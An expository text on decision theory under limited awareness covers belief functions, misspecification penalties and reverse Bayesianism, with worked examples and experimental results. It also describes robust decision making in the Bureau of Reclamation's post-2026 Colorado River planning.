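A person with coarse awareness may be unable to give an outcome a single value but still know what values it might have. Suppose an old refrigerator leaks with probability 0.3, and its owner knows only that a leak is worth either −100 or −5. With probability 0.7 it doesn't leak and the payoff is 10. The owner has a probability for each coarse state, "leak" and "no leak", but not for each possible value of a leak.

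Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, show what such information implies. For any set A of payoffs, some coarse states guarantee a payoff in A, some rule it out and others leave the matter open. This gives two numbers:

belief in A = the total probability of the states whose possible payoffs all lie in A

plausibility of A = the total probability of the states with at least one possible payoff in A

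| Set of payoffs | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | 0.3 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| −100 or −5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −5 or 10 | 0.7 | 1 |

Unlike probabilities, beliefs in a set and its complement need not add up to 1. For example, belief in −100 is 0 and belief in "−5 or 10" is 0.7. The missing 0.3 is the probability of a leak whose severity is unknown.

The probabilities of the coarse states can come from ordinary records. In Jaffray and Wakker's example, a shopkeeper must decide whether to miss a concert to serve a last customer, who is certain to buy a television. He knows that 60 per cent of customers own a cheap set, 30 per cent a medium-priced one and 10 per cent an expensive one, and that people buy either in the same price range as before or in the next one up. He can conclude only that the chance of selling an expensive set is between 10 and 40 per cent.

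The value of the refrigerator depends on how the 0.3 probability of a leak is divided between severe and mild leaks. If every leak is severe, the refrigerator is worth 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 10 = −23. If every leak is mild, it is worth 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 10 = 5.5. Any other division gives a value in between.

To turn this range into a score, Jaffray and Wakker give a weight w to the worst payoff in each coarse state and 1 − w to the best:

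V(a) = the sum, over coarse states s, of P(s) × [w × u(worst in s) + (1 − w) × u(best in s)]

In general, w may vary with the two payoffs. With a single w, the refrigerator scores 5.5 − 28.5w, so the householder should prefer it to a sure 0 only if w is below about 0.19. Without a w, she has only the range, which includes 0, so she may be unable to compare the two options. The same difficulty arises for imprecise probabilities.

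The formula applies Hurwicz's rule within each coarse state and expected utility across the coarse states. Jaffray and Wakker derive it by applying Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions where the chooser has no probabilities and keeping Savage's sure-thing principle where she has them. Under this principle, her preference between two acts depends only on the states in which the acts differ.

The principle can fail inside a coarse state. If a state combines three cases, acts that yield (10, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 0) tie, as the farmer's crops did under the same conditions. If both acts yielded 10 in the third case, the second would yield 10 for certain and would be strictly better, although the acts would still differ only in the middle case. Jaffray and Wakker accept the tie to preserve objectivity, even though it violates strong dominance. They note that the chooser never strictly prefers the dominated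 act.

### From coarse awareness to caution

Other economists derived results similar to Jaffray and Wakker's by assuming that the chooser has overlooked something, which Jaffray and Wakker did not assume. Mukerji's *Understanding the nonadditive probability decision model* (1996) shows that a person who knows that her picture of the future is incomplete has beliefs that do not add up as probabilities do. Ghirardato's *Coping With Ignorance* (1995) gives conditions under which someone who knows that her states are too coarse ranks acts with a belief function.

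In one version of Ghirardato's model, the chooser values each coarse state at its worst payoff, so the refrigerator is worth −23. If she then learns that a leak is severe only when the family is asleep, and that this accounts for 0.06 of the 0.3 probability of a leak, the refrigerator's value rises to 0.06 × (−100) + 0.24 × (−5) + 7 = −0.2. Ghirardato argues that as a person's understanding becomes finer, she behaves more like someone who follows Savage's theory, provided that her understanding is faithful to reality.

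An analyst who uses these models has to know the chooser's coarse states and the payoffs that might occur in each. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, infer the coarse states from her choices instead. They argue that someone who worries about missing details has a reason to hedge. Suppose one share pays 10 if some detail she has not thought of turns out one way and 0 if it turns out the other way, while a second share pays the reverse. Each has a worst case of 0. If a coin toss decides between them after the detail is settled, her expected payoff is 5 either way, so she may prefer the toss to both shares. Under expected utility, she could not prefer the toss if she were indifferent between the shares. Tossing the coin first would not help, because she would then hold a single share when the detail was settled.

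Epstein and colleagues study choices between menus, sets of options from which a person will later pick one. In one model, she expects to learn every relevant detail before picking, but doesn't know how likely the details are. She values a menu at its lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions. In the other, she expects to learn only which coarse state has occurred. She will then pick the option with the best worst case in that state, and she values the menu at the weighted average of these worst cases. A menu with the old refrigerator as its only option would again be worth −23.

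All these methods need limits on how good or bad the hidden payoffs can be. Epstein and colleagues assume in the first model that the person is certain which option will turn out worst, and in the second that she is also certain which will turn out best. They call such assumptions "excess baggage". The limits matter because one extreme case can determine the result. If a leak could also have a payoff of −10,000, the lower end of the refrigerator's range would drop from −23 to −2,993, however unlikely that case was. Adding any number of cases with payoffs between −100 and −5 would not change the range.

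A range therefore suits a leak of unknown severity better than a consequence nobody has imagined, because the householder cannot set limits on something unimagined. Svetlova and van Elst count Mukerji's and Ghirardato's models among the theories that keep Savage's complete list of states.

### A penalty for distrusting the model

Analysts may also have a complete table of outcomes and probabilities but doubt that it is right. *Making Decisions Under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2020) proposes a rule for this case. The chooser has a set Q of "structured" models, each with a substantive reason behind it, but regards all of them as simplifications. A model is misspecified if it differs from the process that produces the outcomes.

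She scores an act by considering every probability distribution p over the outcomes, including those that none of her models gives:

V(a) = the lowest value, over all p, of [expected utility of a under p + c(p, Q)]

The penalty c(p, Q) is zero if p is one of her models and grows as p moves away from the nearest one. Because it is added to the expected utility, a distribution far from all her models lowers the score only if it is very bad for the act. A common choice is c = λ × R(p, q), where q is the nearest model and R is relative entropy:

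R(p, q) = the sum, over outcomes i, of p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i))

The number λ measures how much she trusts her models. With a single model q, the lowest value works out as:

V(a) = −λ × ln(the sum, over outcomes i, of q(i) × e^(−u(i)/λ))

Suppose the householder's model gives probabilities of 0.05 to a severe leak (utility −100), 0.25 to a mild one (−5) and 0.7 to no leak (10). The expected utility is 0.75. The table shows how the score falls as she trusts the model less. It also shows the probability of a severe leak in the distribution that produces each score.

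| λ | Probability of a severe leak | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 13% | −3.2 |
| 50 | 30% | −9.9 |
| 10 | 99.9% | −70.0 |

The penalty makes her cautious mainly about the worst outcome. At λ = 100, the probability of that outcome more than doubles, while the probability of a mild leak hardly changes.

### Outcomes the penalty cannot reach

A relative entropy penalty accounts for wrong probabilities on listed outcomes, but not for outcomes missing from the list. If every model assigns an outcome zero probability, any distribution that assigns it a positive probability has an infinite penalty, because p(i)/q(i) then involves dividing by zero. The chooser therefore never considers that distribution. If the householder's model assigned zero probability to damage to the ozone layer, her scores would be those in the table, however terrible the damage and however small λ.

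Giving the outcome a tiny probability changes the score abruptly. Suppose she adds a catch-all with a probability of 0.001 and a utility of −1,000, and scales down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. The expected utility falls only from 0.75 to about −0.25, but at λ = 100 the score falls from −3 to −314. So the rule is very sensitive to whether she lists an outcome and to the utility she gives it.

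Some other methods replace the penalty with the set of all distributions within a certain distance of the model, and score an act by its value under the worst of them. If the analyst measures distance by how much probability moves, a radius of 0.02 lets her move two percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other, including one with zero probability in the model. Moving those points from "no leak" to an outcome worth −1,000 would lower the refrigerator's value from 0.75 to about −19.

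Another measure, Wasserstein distance, also counts how far the probability moves. If the analyst measures this in units of utility, moving the 5 per cent chance of a severe leak from −100 to −200 uses 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. With a radius of 5, the refrigerator could therefore be worth as little as −4.25.

Distance-based sets of both kinds can include outcomes beyond the model's range. If a forecast for Castle Bravo had given no probability to yields above 7 megatons, a chooser using a relative-entropy penalty would never have considered 15 megatons. A distance-based set could have included that yield, because it lies on the same scale. But the analyst has to define the space of outcomes before she can measure distances in it. The engineers of 1930 had no space of outcomes that included damage to the ozone layer, so they would not have found that possibility using either kind of distance.

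### How much distrust?

Doubting each model is different from doubting which model to use. Suppose the householder has a second model that gives a severe leak a probability of 0.10 and a mild one 0.20. At λ = 100, the refrigerator scores −3.2 under the first model and −10.9 under the second, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' rule uses the lower score. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) separates these two sources of caution. A smaller penalty makes a person more cautious about each model, and a more pessimistic way of combining the scores makes her more cautious about the choice between models.

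She could instead weight the two models equally and add a second relative-entropy penalty, with its own parameter θ, for distrust of the weights. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) proves that the two penalties merge into one if and only if θ equals λ. If they are equal, the exponentials and logarithms cancel, leaving one penalty applied to the average model, in which a severe leak has a probability of 0.075. The refrigerator then scores −7.1, and the score depends only on the average model, not on how she divided her uncertainty into models. If θ and λ differ, the division can affect the score, much as splitting outcomes affects the results of the rules for choice without probabilities.

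Another proposal, *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026), has separate settings for how much ambiguity a person perceives, her attitude towards it, and her fear that all her models are wrong. It criticises an earlier Bayesian rule for leaving out attitude towards ambiguity, which makes the rule favour ambiguity.

The models in Q come from theory and data, but the penalty largely reflects an attitude towards misspecification. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) applies the same idea to researchers who want to limit their losses from bad estimates. Its basic conditions leave the form of the penalty open, and different penalties represent different attitudes.

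The householder can at least use records to check whether a value of λ is too cautious. At λ = 100, she acts as if the probability of a severe leak were 13 per cent instead of 5. If that were the true rate, the chance of ten or fewer severe leaks among 200 similar refrigerators would be less than one in a thousand. So if her records show ten in 200, she is guarding against an error that they practically rule out. But if she has records of only 20 refrigerators, with one severe leak, her caution is reasonable, because a rate of 13 per cent would produce one or none about a quarter of the time.

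Critics doubt that analysts allow for enough ways of being wrong. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) objects that the models in such studies often make strong assumptions, which the distributions around them relax only modestly. In published articles, authors often don't state whether those distributions cover everything they think feasible. But Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that someone who allows for too many ways of being wrong may find little of value to say about the decision. At λ = 10, for example, the householder's score depends almost entirely on the severe leak, and it would hardly change if the chance of a mild one doubled.

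## Revising probabilities when a new possibility comes to light

A householder who sets aside probability for unlisted outcomes, or who distrusts her model, is preparing for possibilities she cannot name. Once somebody names one, she has to give it a probability. Her probabilities must still add up to 1, so she has to reduce at least one of the others.

The standard rule for changing probabilities, conditionalisation, does not tell her where. It applies when a person learns that a proposition A, which she had already considered, is true. Her new probability for any proposition B is then her old probability for B given A:

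new P(B) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The rule removes the possibilities that A excludes and scales up the rest. Suppose a repairer thinks a refrigerator keeps stopping because of its thermostat (0.6) or its motor (0.4). If he tests the motor and finds it sound, the probability that the thermostat is at fault rises to 1. But if a colleague suggests that the voltage in the house may be dropping, a cause the repairer had never considered, he has no earlier probability for it to put into the formula. Assigning it a probability of zero would not help, because conditionalisation never raises a probability of zero.

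### Keeping the old ratios

In 2013 Karni and Vierø proposed that the old possibilities should keep their ratios to one another. If the repairer gives a voltage drop a probability of 0.2, he divides the remaining 0.8 in the old proportion of 6 to 4, which gives 0.48 for the thermostat and 0.32 for the motor. If t is the newcomer's share, each old probability becomes:

new P(A) = (1 − t) × P(A)

Karni and Vierø called the rule reverse Bayesianism. The name fits because conditionalisation reverses the change. If the repairer later rules out a voltage drop, he divides 0.48 and 0.32 by their sum, 0.8, and gets 0.6 and 0.4 again.

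Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe a case in which the rule is clearly right. An urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, and someone adds an unknown number of red ones. Drawing a black marble is still exactly as likely as drawing a white one, because the numbers of black and white marbles haven't changed. Karni and Vierø's general argument has the same form, but is about preferences. The old list of possibilities is still part of the new one, and a person's preferences, assuming the truth is on the old list, should stay the same.

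The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and this can matter more than the ratios. Suppose replacing the thermostat is worthwhile only if the probability that it is at fault is above 0.5. Replacing it is then a mistake if the voltage drop gets a share above one sixth, but reverse Bayesianism allows a share of 0.02 or 0.9. The rule also does not determine what happens to any probability reserved for further surprises. Becker and colleagues point out that a discovery may suggest that fewer possibilities remain, or that there are more than anyone thought.

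The rule is stricter when a discovery divides an existing category instead of adding a new one. Suppose the repairer learns that thermostats can stick open or stick shut. Both are thermostat faults, so the thermostat and the motor must keep their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. He only has to decide how to divide the 0.6 between the two thermostat faults.

### New possibilities that are evidence about old ones

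In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may hold in limited settings like these but deny that rationality always requires it. They state the rule for pairs of simple, incompatible propositions and exclude negations. Otherwise, the ratio of "thermostat" to "not the thermostat" would have to stay at 6 to 4, and the ratio of "motor" to "not the motor" at 4 to 6, leaving no probability for the voltage drop. They argue that even this version of the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones.

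One of their examples comes from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but they had not thought of special relativity. Once Einstein presented the theory, physicists had reason to become more confident that the measured speed is always the same, relative to the possibility that it varies with the observer's motion.

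In a more everyday case, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than being just warm friends or acquaintances. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. The table adds illustrative probabilities, including 0.5 for the party.

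| | Before | Afterwards, if there is no party | Afterwards, if there is a party | Afterwards, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Warm friends | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Acquaintances | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Before the party was considered as a possibility, an affair was eight times as likely as a warm friendship. Now the two are equally likely. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at 8 to 1, even though the party explains the visit without an affair.

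The third example involves refinement. You are deciding whether to see a foreign film without knowing which one is showing, and you think a thriller and a comedy are equally likely. Then you realise that the dialogue may be easy or hard to follow, which matters because your French and German are poor. The owner of the cinema is simple-minded, so you expect easy dialogue, and you associate easy dialogue with thrillers. Suppose you give easy dialogue a probability of 0.8, and a thriller 0.7 if the dialogue is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, whereas under reverse Bayesianism it should have stayed at 0.5.

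Defenders of the rule can object that you already knew about the owner, so you are only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have used this knowledge earlier, because you had not thought of dialogue as a way films differ. Another defence divides the change into two steps. First your awareness grows and all ratios stay the same, and then you learn something that shifts them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, since nothing happens between the two steps for you to learn from. That seems right in the film example, where the only new thing is the distinction itself, which makes an old fact relevant.

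### When the ratios do stay the same

The party example suggests a weaker principle, since your probabilities on the assumption that there is no party are the same as before. Steele and Stefánsson's condition, Awareness Rigidity, requires that a person's new probabilities, given that the truth lies among the old possibilities, equal her old ones. Bradley defends essentially this condition as the conservative way to change one's beliefs. It gives sensible answers in the party and physics examples, but not in the film example. The old possibilities there have each been split in two but still cover everything, so the condition would keep the probability of a thriller at 0.5.

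The philosopher Anna Mahtani found another counterexample, which Steele and Stefánsson quote in their book. Someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The coin is still fair, so heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and "lion" should fall, perhaps to 0.4, with 0.1 for Stonehenge.

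Reverse Bayesianism cannot produce this answer. Heads was as likely as tails and also as likely as "lion", and the rule keeps both ratios fixed. "Lion" must therefore still be as likely as tails, so Stonehenge gets a probability of zero. Before the discovery, "tails" and "lion" were two names for one possibility. Now that they are distinct, you need knowledge about coins to decide which should keep the 0.5, because the old probabilities do not settle it.

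Steele and Stefánsson's restricted version of the rule specifies when a ratio survives. For an expansion, the new probability of an old possibility A has two parts:

new P(A) = P(A given the old list) × P(old list) + P(A given the newcomer) × P(newcomer)

All the probabilities on the right of the formula are new ones. Suppose Awareness Rigidity holds for A and for a rival B, so that the new probability of each, given the old list, equals its old probability. Suppose also that the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the choice between them, meaning that it either excludes both or, if true, would leave their ratio unchanged. The formula then multiplies the old probabilities of A and B by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. A voltage drop excludes both of the repairer's other explanations, so he can keep his ratio of 6 to 4. The party is not evidentially irrelevant, because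 if it is real, a warm friendship is eight times as likely as an affair.

Steele and Stefánsson admit that this is not an independent norm, since the conclusion follows logically from the conditions. But it is useful because it prompts an analyst to ask whether the new possibility, if true, would favour one old possibility over another. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues, by contrast, that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results, and that a theory must also consider people's attitudes towards propositions they are unaware of.

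In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos argues that a theory must first describe how a person's set of possibilities changes, and only then how she extends her beliefs to the new set. The coin example does not separate these two tasks. The first would include working out that Stonehenge is a kind of tails. Reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second task and cannot accomplish the first.

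### Discoveries that arrive with evidence

People often learn of a new possibility and receive evidence about it at the same time. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) proposes a rule for such cases called extended Bayesianism. In Piermont's example, a patient assigns a probability of 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to diseases B and C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2.

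The patient first extends his old probabilities to the longer list without changing any totals, and then conditionalises. If he divides C equally, the four probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Removing C2 and dividing the others by 7/8 leaves 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, because the evidence contradicts no part of either, but C is now less likely relative to both. The rule does not determine how to divide C, so the probability of A could be anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3.

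If the evidence rules out part of every old category, the rule allows almost any new probabilities. Suppose the doctor had instead described a new blood marker that some patients with each disease have and others lack, and told the patient that he lacks it. He can't tell from his old probabilities how common the marker is in each disease, so the rule requires only that anything that had zero probability before still has zero probability. Piermont calls such a discovery a paradigm shift.

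This flexibility covers only part of the film example. If you become certain that the dialogue was easy, extended Bayesianism lets you give a thriller almost any probability. But if you only become more confident of it, you have ruled nothing out, and the probability of a thriller has to stay at exactly 0.5. It is hard to see why the last step to certainty should make so much difference.

Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, handles the film example more easily. Dietrich extends Savage's theory to people whose lists of states and outcomes can both become finer or longer, and derives three rules from six conditions on preferences:

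- Outcomes that appear on both lists keep their relative utilities. The numbers may change only as temperatures do when someone converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.
- States that appear on both lists keep the ratios of their probabilities.
- Events with objective probabilities, such as the toss of a fair coin, keep those probabilities however the person describes the world.

Only states that are not split keep their probability ratios, so the total probability of a split category can change. In one of Dietrich's examples, a person thinks a war between two countries is likely while treating "war" as a single possibility. After dividing it into an attack by one country and an attack by the other, the person finds each implausible, and so thinks war is unlikely. In the film example, the new distinction splits every state, so no state appears on both lists and the rule on ratios does not restrict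 your probabilities. Dietrich's theory therefore allows the reasonable change about the film, but it also allows the shifts that occur when a questionnaire divides a category, which psychologists count as errors.

The arguments for conditionalisation do not settle which of these rules is right. One of the best known is that someone who plans to revise her beliefs in any other way will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Steele and Stefánsson observe that this argument concerns plans, and a person cannot plan her response to a possibility she has not thought of. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, examines several such arguments and finds that they support the same rule when a person gains new evidence, but not when she becomes aware of a new possibility.

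### Was the possibility missing from the list?

All of this assumes that a person's probabilities for the possibilities she can name add up to 1. In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson considers this assumption absurd. Suppose a filmgoer can name only comedies and thrillers. If her probabilities for these two genres add up to 1, she is certain that the film is one or the other, and should be willing to bet her life on it. But she can be unable to name another genre without believing that there are none. Newcomers to cinema often suspect that a film belongs to a genre they have never heard of.

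On this view the filmgoer should have a catch-all from the start. Suppose she gives comedy 0.5, thriller 0.3 and "something else" 0.2. When she learns that dramas exist, she divides the 0.2, perhaps into 0.15 for drama and 0.05 for other genres, and leaves comedy and thriller unchanged. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), de Canson calls this the refinement view, because it treats apparent expansions as refinements of a catch-all. He argues that the view follows from orthodox Bayesianism, which therefore needs no amendment.

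Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all makes sense to the person meant to hold it. To define "everything else", she would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which she lacks. They use a catch-all only for someone who suspects that her list is incomplete. De Canson would use one for anyone who does not positively believe that the list is complete, including someone who has momentarily forgotten that dramas exist.

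The bet is a strong reason to give people a catch-all, but a catch-all doesn't answer every question about revision. If the filmgoer decides that a drama has a probability of 0.4, the 0.2 she set aside is too small. She must take the rest from comedy and thriller, and the catch-all doesn't determine how much to take from each. It also doesn't help with the distinction between easy and hard dialogue, which splits the genres she could already name.

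### Do people keep the ratios?

Becker and colleagues ran two experiments to find out. In the first, 344 people at two German universities watched 20 draws from an urn of 60 balls. Unknown to them, 24 balls carried a prize of 80 tokens and 36 a prize of 190. The participants estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. The experimenters then drew a ball with a new prize from a second urn and emptied that urn into the first. The second urn held 15 balls, a number the participants did not know, so the true proportions of the two original prizes fell from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, as in the repairer's case.

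The new prize was 15 tokens for some participants and 375 for others. The researchers told about half of the participants that the original urn held only two prizes, and warned the rest that new prizes might be added. The table shows how the ratio between the two old probabilities changed. The Bayes factor measures how many times more likely the data are if there was no average change than if there was one, and the researchers treat values above 3 as strong support for no average change.

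| Group | People | Size of the average change | Kept exactly the same ratio | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, new prize 15 | 75 | 0.007 | 23 | 14.8 |
| No warning, new prize 375 | 75 | 0.039 | 12 | 6.6 |
| Warning, new prize 15 | 93 | 0.016 | 23 | 9.7 |
| Warning, new prize 375 | 100 | 0.007 | 10 | 16.4 |

The true ratio was 0.67, so the average changes are tiny. People did take the new balls into account. On average, they lowered their estimates for the 80-token prize by 0.08 to 0.10 and for the 190-token prize by 0.11 to 0.14, close to the correct 0.08 and 0.12. But only 68 of the 343 people in the table kept the ratio exactly the same. The others moved it slightly up or down, and in three groups these movements balanced out. In the last group, 61 people moved it one way and 29 the other, a difference unlikely to be due to chance according to a standard test.

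Hardly anyone reserved probability for an unknown prize. Participants' estimates could add up to less than 1, but before the surprise 327 of the 344 gave estimates that totaled exactly 1, including 182 of the 193 who had heard the warning. The warning did raise the prices people asked for, which averaged about 137 tokens among those who had heard it and 110 among the others. Becker and colleagues think hope outweighed fear, though they note that asking for selling prices tends to raise the value people put on uncertain prospects.

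The second experiment, which *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail, involved 174 students at Warwick Business School. They drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, and after every draw estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and of any other colour. Again the researchers found no systematic change in the ratios when a new colour appeared, but the evidence is weaker. Some Bayes factors were as low as 1.5, which is close to uninformative. Many people who kept a ratio the same had also left all their old estimates unchanged (46 out of 75 in one task), possibly because the screen had a button that filled in their previous answers.

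The students' estimates for a new colour and for any further colours added up to significantly more than their earlier estimate for "any other colour", so the new colour's probability did not come only from what they had set aside. Support theory predicts this increase, since people tend to give a category more probability once it has been broken down into specific possibilities. About a third of the students still expected another colour after 30 draws.

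In both experiments, keeping the ratio was plainly the right answer, because new balls or colours carried no information about the old ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about cases like the surprise party. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), also includes situations in which the whole regime may have changed. In those situations, people eventually gave up their old model and adopted a completely different one, which fits Steele and Stefánsson's restricted rule better than Karni and Vierø's general one.

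### What an outcome is worth after it has been split

Karni and Vierø's theory of growing awareness revises only probabilities, but a new distinction can also change values. Suppose a householder has always pictured ammonia leaks happening by day, and gives a leak a utility of −25. She then realises that one leak in five happens while the family is asleep, with a utility of −400, which lowers the average utility of a leak to −100. The chance of a leak is still 0.1, but the expected utility of the refrigerator drops from 6.5 to −1. If having no refrigerator has a utility of 0, she would now do better without one.

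If she had taken her original figure from accident records that included night-time leaks, it would already have been −100, and the split would have changed nothing. Jeffrey's formula relates the value of a category to the values of its parts at any one time, but it does not require the category's value to stay the same after a discovery.

Dietrich's rules do not require this either. If the householder replaces "leak" with two finer outcomes, the outcomes she has not split keep their relative utilities, but the rules do not tie the utilities of the two new outcomes to that of the old one. An observer also cannot always describe her with one permanent scale of utilities. Suppose that in one setting she considers a holiday, a car and nothing, and values the holiday and the car equally. In a second, she considers a car, a kitchen and nothing, and values the car and the kitchen equally. In a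 third, she considers a kitchen, a holiday and nothing, and values the holiday at twice the kitchen. Each pair of settings shares only two outcomes, which she ranks the same way in both, so she obeys the rules. But no single scale fits all three settings, because the first two together make the holiday worth one kitchen and the third makes it worth two.

A stronger connection between old and new values is possible if the person expects her awareness to grow. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, consider someone deciding whether to become a parent. She may later discover that how sociable her child is affects how much she enjoys spending time with other people, though she has not yet thought of this. They propose that she defer to a version of herself who is more aware but otherwise the same. If she does not know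 how that person would value an outcome, its value now should be an average over the possibilities:

value now = the sum, over possible later values, of P(later value) × later value

If she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she will come to value parenthood at 20 and a 0.3 chance that she will value it at −10, she should value it now at 11. The formula assumes that she is sure her awareness will grow, that nothing else about her will change, that she expects to keep her probabilities for the events in her table, and that she does not mind which values she ends up with. It also covers only later values she has considered. The householder who valued a leak at −25 had not considered revising that figure, so she did not violate the formula.

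## Planning methods that test policies against many futures

A person deciding whether to become a parent can allow only for changes in her values that she has considered. A government planning a dam faces the same problem with rainfall, demand and technology over several decades. Many policy analysts have therefore stopped trying to agree on one list of outcomes with one set of probabilities. They look instead for plans that do acceptably well across very different futures, or that people can change as they learn more.

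### Robust decision making

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts first agree with the people involved on the uncertain factors, the options, the measures of success and a model, usually a computer simulation, of how each option performs. They run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertain factors. They then look for the conditions in which an option fails, redesign it to cope with them, and run the new version through the futures again.

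Success may mean reaching a fixed goal or keeping regret low. Minimax regret ranks options only by their largest regret, but users of robust decision making more often count the futures in which an option's regret stays small. Suppose that, across 1,000 futures, one option has a regret of 50 in one future and 1 in each of the others, while a second option has a regret of 40 in every future. The second option is better under minimax regret, but the first has small regret in more futures.

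Scenario discovery is the search for conditions in which an option fails. A common algorithm starts with a "box" containing every run and repeatedly trims off a thin slice in which failures are rare. Coverage is the share of all failures that end up in the box, and density is the share of runs in the box that are failures. In *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the EMA Workbench software package, 89 of 882 runs are cases of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100 per cent and its coverage is 45/89, or 51 per cent. The box also restricts six factors, which makes it hard to explain to a minister or a water board. According to *Scenario discovery*, there is often a trade-off between coverage, density and ease of interpretation.

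### The Colorado River in 2026

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico, and the rules for running its two largest reservoirs expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge, compares possible replacements in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). It chose not to rely on probabilities because its earlier risk forecasts had understated the danger and contributed to weak protection against the drought that began in 2000.

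It simulated each option in 400 futures with different river flows. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet. If the lake falls ten feet below that level, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity and may not reliably release enough water downstream. In the table, flows and cuts are in million acre-feet (maf) a year, and 1 maf is about 1.2 cubic kilometres.

| Option | Largest planned cut in deliveries | Futures in which the lake stays above 3,500 feet, 2027–2039 | Average flow in 2027–2036 at or below which the lake is likely to fall too low |
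|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 19.6 |
| Basic coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 11.9 |
| Supply driven | 2.1 | 35% | 12.5 |
| Preferred option | 3.6 | 58% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 9.3 |
| Maximum flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 8.1 |

The last column comes from scenario discovery. The Bureau of Reclamation describes the method in *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the January draft (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty). The bureau tested one measure of river flow at a time to make the results easy to interpret. It set each threshold so that about 90 per cent of the futures it classed as safe really were safe.

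A reader can compare these thresholds with the historical record without assigning a probability to any future. The bureau estimates that flows in the ten years to 2026 averaged about 11.5 maf, the lowest on record. If the next ten years are as dry, the lake will probably fall too low under basic coordination or the supply-driven option, while the preferred option has a margin of 1.4 maf. The safer options mostly require deeper cuts. The preferred option protects the lake less well than enhanced coordination but releases more water from Glen Canyon Dam and imposes smaller cuts on average.

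Outsiders helped with the redesign through an online version of the model. By November 2025, 791 people had registered to use it, and users had created 356 strategies. The tool played a large part in shaping the maximum flexibility option.

### What the percentages depend on

The preferred option succeeds in 58 per cent of the futures on the bureau's list, but this does not mean it has a 58 per cent chance of success. Treating the share as a probability would mean applying Laplace's rule to the 400 futures, and the result would change if the bureau listed different ones.

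According to its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation made the list by taking 200 flow sequences from three existing collections, then adding 200 more with an algorithm that picks each new sequence to be as different as possible from those already chosen. This fills gaps in the range of conditions, but it doesn't make common conditions appear more often than rare ones. The bureau also removed 996 of the 5,600 sequences in one collection because their high flows seemed dubious.

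If the bureau had added 100 futures so dry that every option failed, the preferred option's share would have dropped from 58 to 46 per cent and that of maximum flexibility from 94 to 75, but their order would have stayed the same. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, likewise found in a case study that the choice of scenarios significantly affected robustness scores but had little effect on rankings. This supports the bureau's practice of using the shares mainly to compare options. But rankings can change if one option does well in dry futures and another in wet ones. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, also about the Colorado basin, warns that assumptions about the range and independence of the factors can affect which policies look most robust.

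Experts quoted in Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* objected that the draft's flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change, and that some of the cuts were too small. In at least half of the futures, though, the driest ten-year period is drier than any since 1906. The objection to the size of the cuts is harder to answer, because even under the preferred option the lake falls too low at some point in 42 per cent of the futures.

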